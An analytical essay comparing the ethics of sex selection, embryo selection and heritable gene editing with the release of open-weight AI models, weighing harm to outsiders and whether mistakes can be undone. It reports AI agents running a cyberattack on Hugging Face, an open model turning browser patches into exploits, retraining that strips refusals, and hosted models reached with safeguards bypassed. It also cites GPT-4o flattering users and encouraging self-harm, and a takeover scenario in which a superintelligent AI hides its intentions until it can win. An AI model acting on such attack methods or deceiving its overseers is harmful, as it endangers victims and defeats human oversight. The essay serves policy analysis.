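*Global Estimation and Scenario-Based Projections of Sex Ratio at Birth* (Chao, Gerland and colleagues, 2020) defines the sex ratio at birth as the ratio of male to female live births. Without selection, about 105 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. Males die at higher rates, so the numbers are roughly equal by the time people have children.

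A ratio above the normal 106 boys per 100 girls implies that some girls are missing. *The Estimation of the Number of Aborted Girls in South Korea* (Cho, 2025) estimates how many. In 1981, 448,655 boys were born in South Korea. At the normal ratio, 423,259 girls (448,655 × 100/106) would have been born too, but only 418,754 were, a shortfall of 4,505. The shortfalls from 1981 to 2010 add up to about 340,000. The true number of aborted girls is probably higher, because parents also aborted some boys, which made the shortfall smaller.

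About 45 million female births were missing worldwide between 1970 and 2017, 95% of them in China and India, according to earlier research cited by ZME Science (2021). The same researchers projected another 4.7 million by 2030 in 12 countries where sex ratios at birth were already skewed. According to a BMJ press release (2021), 22 million female births could be lost by 2100 if ratios also rise in other countries at risk.

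The Chinese figures are disputed because many families hid their daughters from officials. *Overestimated SRB and Missing Girls in China* starts with a nominal 12.8 million girls born from 1980 to 2000 who were missing from the 2000 census. About 4.3 million of them were alive but unreported, which left 8.5 million missing. The 2020 census, which counted the same generation as adults, lowered the estimate to 7.32 million.

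The effect on everyone else is harder to measure. In *Sex Ratios and Crime*, Edlund, Li and colleagues examined whether a surplus of young men had contributed to rising crime in China. They used yearly data from 30 provinces, from 1988 to 2004, on arrests for violent and property crimes and on the ratio of men to women aged 16 to 25. Migrants who commit crimes tend to do so where they live, but migrants expect to marry someone from home, so the researchers weighted each province's ratio by where its male residents had been born. They also allowed for income, inequality, police spending and other factors.

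In their preferred estimate, a 1% rise in the ratio of young men to young women increased crime by 3.4%. Over the period, that ratio rose by 4% and crime by 82.4%. The surplus of men would explain 3.4 × 4/82.4, or about 16%, of the increase in crime, which the researchers round to one-seventh. The larger number of men could by itself raise crime by at most 0.5% for each 1% rise in the ratio. Most of the estimated effect would therefore come from changes in how men behaved, perhaps because they were competing for wives or because fewer of them had settled into marriage.

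The result depends on which statistical adjustments the researchers made. In simple comparisons, provinces with more surplus men had more crime, but the relationship turned negative once the researchers allowed for changes common to all provinces in a given year. It became positive again only when they also allowed each province to follow its own trend over time. That adjustment is reasonable, since unmeasured conditions may have changed faster in some provinces than in others. Even so, the margin of error ran from almost no effect to more than twice the estimate. The study suggests that the surplus of men may have raised crime, but it doesn't establish by how much.

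Some people who had no part in the choice may have benefited. Edlund and colleagues found that where women were scarcer, husbands did more housework and wives had more say in household decisions, but women there had less education.

China is also an imperfect example of free choice, because its one-child policy gave parents who wanted a son only one chance to have him. South Korea had no such law, but in 1990 it recorded 116.5 boys born for every 100 girls. About 9% of the expected girls were missing, so the choices of a minority of parents were enough to skew the sex ratio of the whole generation.

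Most of those parents already had daughters. According to The Korea Times (2023), couples with two girls were more likely to continue a third pregnancy if the fetus was male. Among third children in 1993, there were 209.7 boys for every 100 girls.

South Korea's sex ratio at birth then returned to normal. The Asia Business Daily's *'Preference for Sons' is a Thing of the Past* reports that the overall ratio fell to 110.1 in 2000, entered the normal range in 2007 and reached 104.9 in 2020. Asia News Network's *South Korea logged lowest gender ratio at birth last year* reports that it rose slightly in 2021 and then fell to a new low in 2022, when even the ratio among third children was down to 105.4.

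The preference for sons looked deeply rooted but faded within a generation, although the figures alone do not show how much law, changing attitudes or smaller families contributed. Its effects are lasting longer, and some 800,000 men born when the sex ratio was skewed may be unable to marry Korean women, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea's preference for sons*.

### Would parents agree about other traits?

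P2 and P4 depend on each other. If P2 is true and people disagree about what makes a life good, they will choose different embryos, and their choices will partly cancel out. The risk to outsiders increases as people agree more.

Some evidence comes from an experiment published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026 and described in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*. Researchers led by Edmond Awad divided 1,467 American adults into two groups. They asked 735 people whether they would test embryos for four attributes. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one embryo from each pair.

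| Attribute | Willing to test for it | How much less often people chose an embryo with a raised chance |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 percentage points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 percentage points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 percentage points |

People were more reluctant to ask about antisocial behaviour than about heart disease, but once they had the information, they selected against both about equally. A smaller study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps. If real parents behave this way, a company that includes every score in its standard report could make parents' choices more alike, because even couples who would not have asked for an IQ score would see one.

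Savulescu was the study's senior author, and the results support his long-standing view that whether a trait is labelled "medical" matters less than how it affects a child's life. But the journal accepted the design before the team collected any data, and the researchers reported that two of their seven hypotheses failed. The main weakness is that the choices were hypothetical. The scenarios also made the predictions look equally reliable, whereas real scores for behaviour are much less accurate among siblings.

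The study shows broad agreement about which traits to avoid, which is very different from parents competing to give their children an advantage. It did not cover height or extroversion, and most outsiders would benefit if fewer people were antisocial. The study supports the claim that parents might choose alike but provides little evidence about whether outsiders would be worse off.

### Harms that no single couple causes

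Robertson's version of P4 was that the effects on others are too small or too uncertain to justify a ban. The philosopher John Harris similarly holds that the state may interfere only to prevent harms that are "real and present, not future and speculative".

Gyngell and Douglas argue that it is too strict to let the state intervene only when harm is likely. The state may stop parents from feeding a child a poison that kills in 1% of cases, even though the child would probably survive. A more plausible standard would let the state act if a harm is likely or if it would be very severe. A lethal epidemic in a population with too little variety of immune genes could be severe enough.

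A parent might object that her choice makes no difference to the epidemic. Gyngell and Douglas answer with an example from Parfit, in which 1,000 people each press a button. No single press makes a noticeable difference to the victim, but together they amount to torture. The state could surely stop people from pressing the buttons, just as it forbids households to burn rubbish even though one bonfire does little harm.

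They also consider the non-identity problem. If an epidemic comes 200 years after the genetic choices that made it possible, its victims might never have existed without those choices. Most people still think a state should avoid a policy that will cause a distant catastrophe. And if the epidemic comes sooner, some of its victims will be people who were already alive when the choices were made.

These are good replies to anyone who rules out state action altogether. But they justify limits only "in principle", as Gyngell and Douglas accept. A state still needs evidence that parents are choosing a particular trait in large enough numbers to do damage. Such evidence exists for sex, and *Enhancing the collectivist critique* interprets even Nozick's genetic supermarket as allowing the state to intervene to maintain the sex ratio. There is no such evidence yet for polygenic scores.

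P4 therefore depends on the country as well as on the technology. Sex selection may do outsiders no harm in a country where parents have no strong preference for sons. But *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* points out that offering it there can still cause problems abroad, because wealthy couples from societies that favour sons can travel there for treatment.

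### Marginal risk

A person who misuses a model can harm an outsider without help from other users. That person might have caused some or all of the harm even if the model's weights had not been released, so marginal risk includes only the harm that the release adds.

If criminals carry out 100 successful frauds with a newly released model, and 70 of them would have succeeded with some other tool, the release added 30. Counting all 100 exaggerates the effect, but dismissing the release because fraud already existed ignores the 30. The 70 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what the criminals would have done without the model.

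The benefits of a release should also exclude those that would have occurred without it. If a hospital uses an open model to find a security flaw that a hosted model would have found as quickly, the release has not made the hospital safer.

When many releases each add only a little danger, developers have a collective action problem of their own, and Parfit's button example describes it fairly well. Gyngell and Douglas write only about reproduction, so the comparison is an inference, but it gives a reason to judge releases together as well as one at a time.

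Developers' choices could also reduce the variety of models in use. If thousands of companies build products on the same open model, a single hidden flaw could affect them all, much as one disease could spread quickly through people with the same immune genes. Closed models can create the same problem, and open weights might reduce it if they gave companies more models to choose from.

### Attackers with cheap models

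In an assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the release of capable open-source models probably made it easier to build similar models and specialised tools for both defence and attack.

The benefits to defenders appeared first. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. These gains came from AI in general, so open weights account for only part of them.

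In NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three of the agency's staff warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out the steps of an attack with little human help. These frameworks were originally designed for testing an organisation's own defences. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported on November 24 that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

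This is strong evidence that attackers use open models, and it comes from an agency that sees many incidents. It is weaker evidence about how much risk open models add, because attackers can also get illicit access to hosted models through resellers, and NCSC did not estimate how many attacks used each route. Without open models, some attackers would presumably turn to resellers.

The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools were faster and more thorough than people, and cheap to run at scale. They can still add a great deal of harm, because an attacker who can afford to test more systems will find more that are vulnerable. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything NCSC had seen, but many potential victims do not follow it.

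David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. He expected attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. One mistake by a defender's agent might shut down the hospital it was protecting, whereas an attacker loses little even if an agent fails a thousand times. In September, before the NCSC announced the rise in attacks, Martin (2026) reported the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

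Nobody knows what share of users are attackers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that AI use in an attack often leaves no trace in the records that investigators examine. In one unusual case, the evidence survived because the attacker's development framework was still on a device that Sophos could inspect. Sophos sells security products and has a reason to stress the threat, but the lack of evidence is also a reason to doubt precise claims in either direction.

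There is even less to measure for biology, and no public study appears to have measured how much open models have contributed to an actual or attempted biological attack. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei supports his fear about attackers with the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, but this is an argument about what could happen. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss measured only what a model could do.

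### A defender with an open model

In July 2026, AI agents ran an attack from beginning to end against Hugging Face, which hosts most of the well-known open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

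The company used AI to detect the intrusion and then to investigate it. It first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models for analysis. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. The company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems.

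Here an open model did a job that the hosted models the company tried had refused to do, so it provided a benefit beyond what those models offered. The model had been available for only a month. Amodei and others who doubt that wide access helps defenders need to account for cases like this one.

But this is one case, reported by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. A hosted service could have provided the same benefit if it had a quick way to verify investigators and relax its safeguards for them, though Hugging Face would have had to send its secrets to the provider. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. When it published the account, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open model or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed.

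### Which unknown matters most

The effects of a release on outsiders can be put into a simple formula:

net external harm = users × share who misuse the model × added harm per misuser − benefit to defenders

The added harm excludes harm that misusers would have caused anyway, and the benefit likewise excludes good that would have happened anyway. A positive result means that outsiders lose overall. The formula leaves out what honest users gain for themselves, because P4 concerns only other people.

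The numbers below are invented. Each row describes one release with a million users and a benefit to defenders of $5 million.

| Assumption | Share who misuse | Added harm per misuser | Total added harm | Net external harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 million | −$3 million |
| Three times as many misusers | 0.3% | $2,000 | $6 million | +$1 million |
| Misusers could have done the same without the model | 0.3% | $0 | $0 | −$5 million |
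| Starting case, plus a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster | 0.1% | $3,000 | $3 million | −$2 million |
| Starting case, plus a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same disaster | 0.1% | $12,000 | $12 million | +$7 million |

Having more users makes the total effect on outsiders larger but does not necessarily turn a gain into a loss, because a popular model attracts more defenders as well as more criminals. A higher share of misusers can turn a gain into a loss, as the second row shows, but only if their misuse adds to the harm outsiders would face anyway. In the third row, outsiders still gain even with 3,000 misusers.

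The added harm per misuser is the most important unknown because it can range from nothing to billions of dollars. In the last two rows, the result depends on whether the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. No test could reliably distinguish between those probabilities for an event that has never happened. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The release goes ahead if the state has to show that outsiders would lose, but not if the developer has to show that they wouldn't.

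The uncertainty is less extreme for routine cybercrime, because investigators can count incidents and estimate losses, even if they often cannot identify the model used. The benefit to defenders could make the net effect positive, particularly if more companies can do what Hugging Face did.

When the same formula is applied to one birth, the number of "users" is one, and the share is replaced by the chance that the child will harm others because of the choice. If that chance is 0.1% and the harm is $2,000, the expected harm is $2. A million births would bring the total to $2 million, the same as in the starting case, but that would take separate decisions by a million couples, while a developer can reach as many people with one decision.

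The formula also underestimates the harm when many parents make the same choice, because the harm per choice grows as more people make it. One couple's choice of a son does almost no harm, so multiplying that harm by the number of couples would give almost nothing, however skewed the sex ratio became. Harm from misuse of a model adds up more simply, because each fraud hurts its victim regardless of how many other frauds occur.

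### P4 for developers and users

P4 holds at least as well for a user who runs a model privately as it does for parents, because her choice hardly contributes to any shared problem, unlike a couple's choice of a son. If she uses the model to attack someone, the state can punish the attack without forbidding everyone else to own a model.

For a developer, P4 has to cover everything the release adds, across all its users. A transcription model easily satisfies P4, but a model that makes it much easier for thousands of criminals to break into hospital computer systems may not, even if most people who download it are honest. For models between these cases, the developer cannot assume that P4 holds and has to give evidence about the particular model.

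The parents' version of P4 also benefits from good statistics. South Korea counts every birth, so its officials could see the sex ratio rise and fall from year to year. No agency has a comparable count of what people do with downloaded weights.

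## Whether the decision can be undone

South Korea's sex ratio returned to normal, although nobody could undo the choices that had skewed it. P5, the premise that mistakes are contained and can be corrected, is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that someone can reverse the act, stop it from spreading, offset the damage, or change the policy before much more harm occurs. A decision that nobody can reverse may still be safe enough if the other three are possible.

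### Choosing an embryo

A couple can change their minds until the clinic transfers an embryo, and even then they may be able to freeze the others. Nobody can reverse a birth, though medicine and good parenting may offset some of the effects of a poor choice.

The effects of embryo selection do stay contained. Selection adds no new variant to the population, because every embryo got its genes from the same two parents and doctors might have picked it by appearance anyway. Any effect also fades if people stop selecting. If a couple choose among five embryos, current scores predict a gain of 2.7 IQ points for their child. She passes on half her genes, so if her partner's parents did not select, the expected gain is about 1.4 points in her children and 0.7 in her grandchildren.

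Each clinic also makes one child at a time, so if a score proves worthless or harmful, a state can stop its use after thousands of births instead of millions. The children already born do not lead to more births of the same kind. Selection therefore fails only the strictest reading of P5.

### Why editing is harder to contain

An edit can introduce a variant that neither parent carried. If a person has one edited copy of a gene, each of her children has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. If each person has two children, the expected number of carriers stays at one in every generation, so an edit does not fade the way a selected advantage does.

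An edited child's descendants could use ordinary single-gene testing to pick embryos without the edit, but only if someone knows that the edit did harm and where it is. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) give the technique's unproven safety as one of three reasons not to use it for at least ten years. They cite unintended genetic changes that could affect future generations, and mosaicism, in which only some of the child's cells carry the edit.

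The law treats editing much more strictly than selection. An editorial in The Guardian (July 2026) reported that no country allows heritable editing and that 70, including Britain, have laws against it. The survey *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* found 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 of which prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of those 75 made exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice.

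The United States blocks embryo editing through its budget. According to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a provision in the 2027 spending legislation bars the Food and Drug Administration from using its funds to receive an application for a trial involving heritably modified embryos, and no trial can lawfully begin without an application. This barrier is less durable than Britain's because Congress has to renew it every year.

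Companies are already looking for ways around these limits. Cathy Tie, the founder of Origin Genomics, has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a legal route past the federal bar, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. A reporter told KQED that another start-up, Preventive, was considering the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. That seems to contradict the survey, but the survey counted only explicit permission, so both could be right if the Emirates have no rule against embryo editing.

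The business is also fragile. Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics, which Tie co-founded earlier, closed in March. Governments can find the laboratory and embryos a company needs, and the clinic willing to transfer them.

After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that the first gene-edited babies, twins, had been born, the Chinese government changed the law and he spent three years in prison, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). A later Chinese guideline bars the use of edited embryos for reproduction, according to *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*. These measures did not help the three edited children already born, but they could prevent more such births, because an edited baby cannot be copied to make another.

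### What the children will say

Defenders of parental choice expect to learn from the children. *The principle of genomic liberty* takes as an explicit premise that children will "grow up and testify their judgements" about what their parents chose. If many people with a certain trait say they would strongly prefer not to have it, future parents can avoid it, professional bodies can advise against it, and the state can restrict it if necessary. Testimony therefore supports P2 as well as P5, because a neutral state can use it to correct mistakes without officials having to define a good life in advance.

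The essay's narrow exception for children who could not communicate protects this testimony. It covers, for example, a child so obedient that she is unable to say anything she has not been told to say. It does not cover a raised risk of bipolar disorder, because most people with the disorder can reflect on their lives between episodes. Nor does it cover autism, as long as the child can communicate in some settings.

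The author gives testimony so much weight that it nearly overrides the strongest right in the essay, parents' right not to use genetic technology at all. He finds it unthinkable to create a child who may be suffering and can never tell anyone, and he considers letting the state require an intervention in that case. But he leans towards leaving the right intact, hoping that nearly all parents would choose to intervene.

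Testimony from selected children comes slowly. If clinics used a new score for 10,000 births a year, 180,000 children would have been born by the time the first group turned 18. Testing a score for heart disease would take several more decades. By then clinics would probably be using different scores, so the first generation would be describing a service that no longer existed. The non-identity problem also makes their testimony hard to interpret.

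Slow feedback is tolerable if little goes wrong in the meantime. It is reasonable to expect this of embryo selection, because the effects are small and the variants are familiar. It is much less reasonable for radical editing, and the essay does not rely on testimony there. Its principle is very permissive, but it would still let the state forbid large alterations that nobody has shown to be safe, such as a genome with many variants found in no other human.

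Harm from open-weight models can become apparent sooner than harm from embryo selection, which may not show until a generation has grown up. A fraud victim can complain the next day, and a security agency may notice a wave of attacks within weeks. But the people who learn of the harm can do much less in response than they could with embryo selection.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored an earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open models, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published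 a better version, but it could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

Taking a model down from the main hosting sites may be worthwhile because it makes the model harder to find, which would stop many casual users. But anyone who already has a copy could still run it or pass it on. The developer also cannot rely on the model's refusals to limit the damage, since further training can remove them.

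Some of the damage can be offset. When a model makes it easier to find a software flaw, the software's owners can fix the flaw, which protects every computer that installs the fix from that attack. But fixes take time to reach users. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can still get ahead of such attacks by sending out updates faster, but they have no comparably quick remedy for a new biological virus.

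### Safeguards that survive retraining

Making a model stop refusing cannot reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by filtering the training data. They flagged documents that contained words associated with dangerous biology. In one version they removed all of these documents, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to teach them the missing material.

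The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks. The tests also used harmless questions as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

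Filtering also denies the knowledge to hospitals and vaccine laboratories. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method, GRAM, that stores sensitive knowledge in removable parts of the model. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way, but when it trains on virology, the researchers mostly freeze its general weights and update a separate virology module. Deleting that module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

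The main test used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a kind of specialist programming. Since each subject's module can be on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on that material, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore by retraining. A third technique, meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, only suppressed it, and a little retraining brought it back.

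A developer could use this method to publish the version without dangerous modules and keep the complete one on its own servers for approved laboratories. Amodei's statement for Anthropic describes the research as a promising way to make open models safer, though Anthropic helped with it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that the researchers have not tried the method at the scale of leading models, and that they measured how well a model predicts text, not what it can do. Some dangerous skills may also be too closely tied to useful ones to separate. That seems most likely for hacking, since finding a flaw is the first step in both attacking a system and repairing it.

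These methods reduce the harm a release could do, but they do not make the release reversible. A developer has to apply them before publishing the weights.

### The lead of closed models

A released model also becomes obsolete. In a year or two, most users will have moved to something better, and defenders will have fixed many of the flaws it could find. This contains the harm better in some fields than in others. A model used for hacking becomes less dangerous as software is updated, but one that could help someone make a virus would lose less of its danger, because human bodies stay the same. Stronger models replace the old ones, so the total danger may not fall.

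How much warning society gets depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The latest measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is from December 3, 2026. For each major open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, but it grows daily until a better open model appears. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

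The gap looks wider in hacking. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on a set of 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI later found a similar gap for GLM-5.3.

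| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months; 6 for the best American model |

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, which would raise Raschka's figure from three months to nearly six. Closed developers may also have had stronger unreleased models for some time. Still, on any of these figures, the lead is only months.

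AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. The gap also provides evidence, because the public has usually used a closed model for two months or more before an open model matches it, and by then the closed model's developer has seen some of the attempts at misuse. This evidence is incomplete, because a hosted model's safeguards and bans deter people who would face neither with a downloaded copy.

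A model's abilities tend to get cheaper to use after release. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed Opus 4.5 and the equivalent of $0.28 for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models of a year earlier. A limit that relies on the cost of hardware therefore delays access by about a year.

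### Waiting for the first disaster

In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that criminals will misuse open weights but still advises against trying to ban them now. He thinks the public hates paying to prevent a threat but overreacts once it strikes, and gives the September 11 attacks and Covid as examples. He concludes that people worried about AI should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

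A takeover by a superintelligent AI passes that test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks hacking fails it, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and the government would then ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism, though he considers it a harder case. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early case might be an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. Alexander expects that to provoke a ban.

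He also gives the best objection to his own argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement, in which case there would be no small disaster before the large one.

Suppose, for illustration, that attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to cross the interval. The chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it triples their frequency, the chance of no warning falls to e^(−1.5), or about 22%, which is much lower but still a large chance of missing the only warning. Even if an attack occurred, investigators would have to discover that the attacker used AI, which often leaves no trace.

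Alexander's second reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and declined it by September. AI-assisted attacks then rose markedly, and in November the House chairs recommended limits on government purchases of Chinese models, a much milder response than the panic he predicted. It may be too early for panic, or the damage may not yet be large enough to cause it.

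He does not address a deeper problem, which is that a ban passed after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave every earlier copy in circulation. If the most capable open model at that point only doubles the effect of an attack, society can probably live with the copies. But laws take time, and developers would keep releasing models between the disaster and the ban. The remaining danger depends on the strongest model released before the ban takes effect, and attackers can improve that model with later training methods.

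Alexander's plan therefore works only if abilities grow slowly enough for a government to act in time. When two closed models appeared in April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, and open models follow closed ones within months. China seems to have succeeded by waiting and then reacting to He Jiankui, but it did not have to deal with copies, as a government would with released model weights.

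His conclusion is still reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, since people can repair systems, compensate victims and live with old hacking tools. In biology, though, it depends on a warning that may never come and a ban that would arrive after the weights had spread.

### What waiting is worth

A simple two-period example separates what is lost by delaying release from what is gained by learning more first. A developer has a finished AI model, and publishing it brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability *q*, the model turns out to be dangerous and causes a loss *L*, which nobody can prevent after release.

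Publishing now has an expected value of 2*b* − *qL*. Alternatively, the developer can wait for one period, learn whether the model is dangerous, and publish only if it is safe. It then gets one period's benefit with probability 1 − *q*, an expected value of (1 − *q*)*b*. Waiting is better if

(1 − *q*)*b* > 2*b* − *qL*, which rearranges to *qL* > (1 + *q*)*b*.

If the chance of danger is 10% and the benefit is 1 per period, the loss *L* must exceed 1.1/0.1, or eleven times one period's benefit. The last column below assumes that the developer waits, learns nothing and publishes anyway, which has an expected value of *b* − *qL*.

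| Loss if dangerous | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 30 | −1.0 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

When the loss is 15, publishing now has a positive expected value, so a regulator who only compared benefits with harms would approve it. But waiting is better, because it keeps the option of not publishing. This is true for any loss between 11 and 20.

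If waiting provides no new information, it only forfeits one period's benefit. The choice is then between publishing now and never publishing, and publishing now is better as long as the loss is below 20.

Real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model with probability *d* and never fails a safe one. Waiting is then better than publishing now if *L* exceeds (1 + *qd*)*b*/(*qd*). For a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, the threshold rises from 11 to 13.5. For one that catches half, it rises to 21, but never publishing is already better at any loss above 20. In this example, a delay can be the best option only if the test catches more than about 53% of dangerous models. A mandatory pause without good tests is therefore hard to defend. Z.AI's two weeks with GLM-5.3 were worthwhile only to the extent that the company could have learned something that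 would change its decision.

The developer can also offer the model as a hosted service in the first period and publish the weights in the second if nothing goes wrong. Suppose hosting provides half the benefit of publishing, and withdrawing a dangerous model cuts the loss by 90%. With a loss of 20, the expected value is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.2, compared with 0.9 for waiting and 0 for publishing now. This is a good argument for staged release, provided the developer would keep the weights private if hosting revealed a danger.

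All of this assumes that nobody else publishes a similar model in the meantime. If a competitor is about to, *L* should include only the risk that this release adds, which may be close to zero. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese and American open models are about three months apart, so an American developer that is catching up would gain little safety from a long delay.

The same calculation leads to a different conclusion about embryos. A couple cannot wait thirty years to learn whether a heart disease score works, because by then they will be too old to have children, and the possible loss from using it now is small and confined to one family. Heritable editing has a larger possible loss, and the ten-year wait that Smith and Hunt recommend would give researchers time to study unintended changes in the laboratory. But if nobody is born from an edited embryo during that time, researchers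 will gain no testimony about what such a life is like.

### Where P5 holds

P5 holds for most private users of AI. Someone who dislikes the model on their computer can delete it, go back to an earlier version or undo their own fine-tuning, so their choice is easier to correct than any parent's. That changes if they upload their modified version for others to download, because they are then in the same position as the developer.

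P5 fails for a developer, who cannot reverse a release or contain it once people have copied the weights. Society can repair the damage from many cyberattacks, but it is doubtful that it could repair the damage from a pandemic. A new policy can affect only later releases. These limits matter little if the model is harmless, but if it might cause harm, the developer cannot use the parents' argument that society will learn from experience and adjust.

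In this respect, publishing a powerful model resembles heritable editing more than embryo selection, because both can put something new into the world that persists without any further decision by the person who made it. Weights are the harder case because a file can reach a million computers in a week, while an edited gene passes to a few children per generation. The comparison is an inference, but a defender of genomic liberty who accepts a ban on large, untested alterations has little reason to object in principle to testing an unusually capable model before its release.
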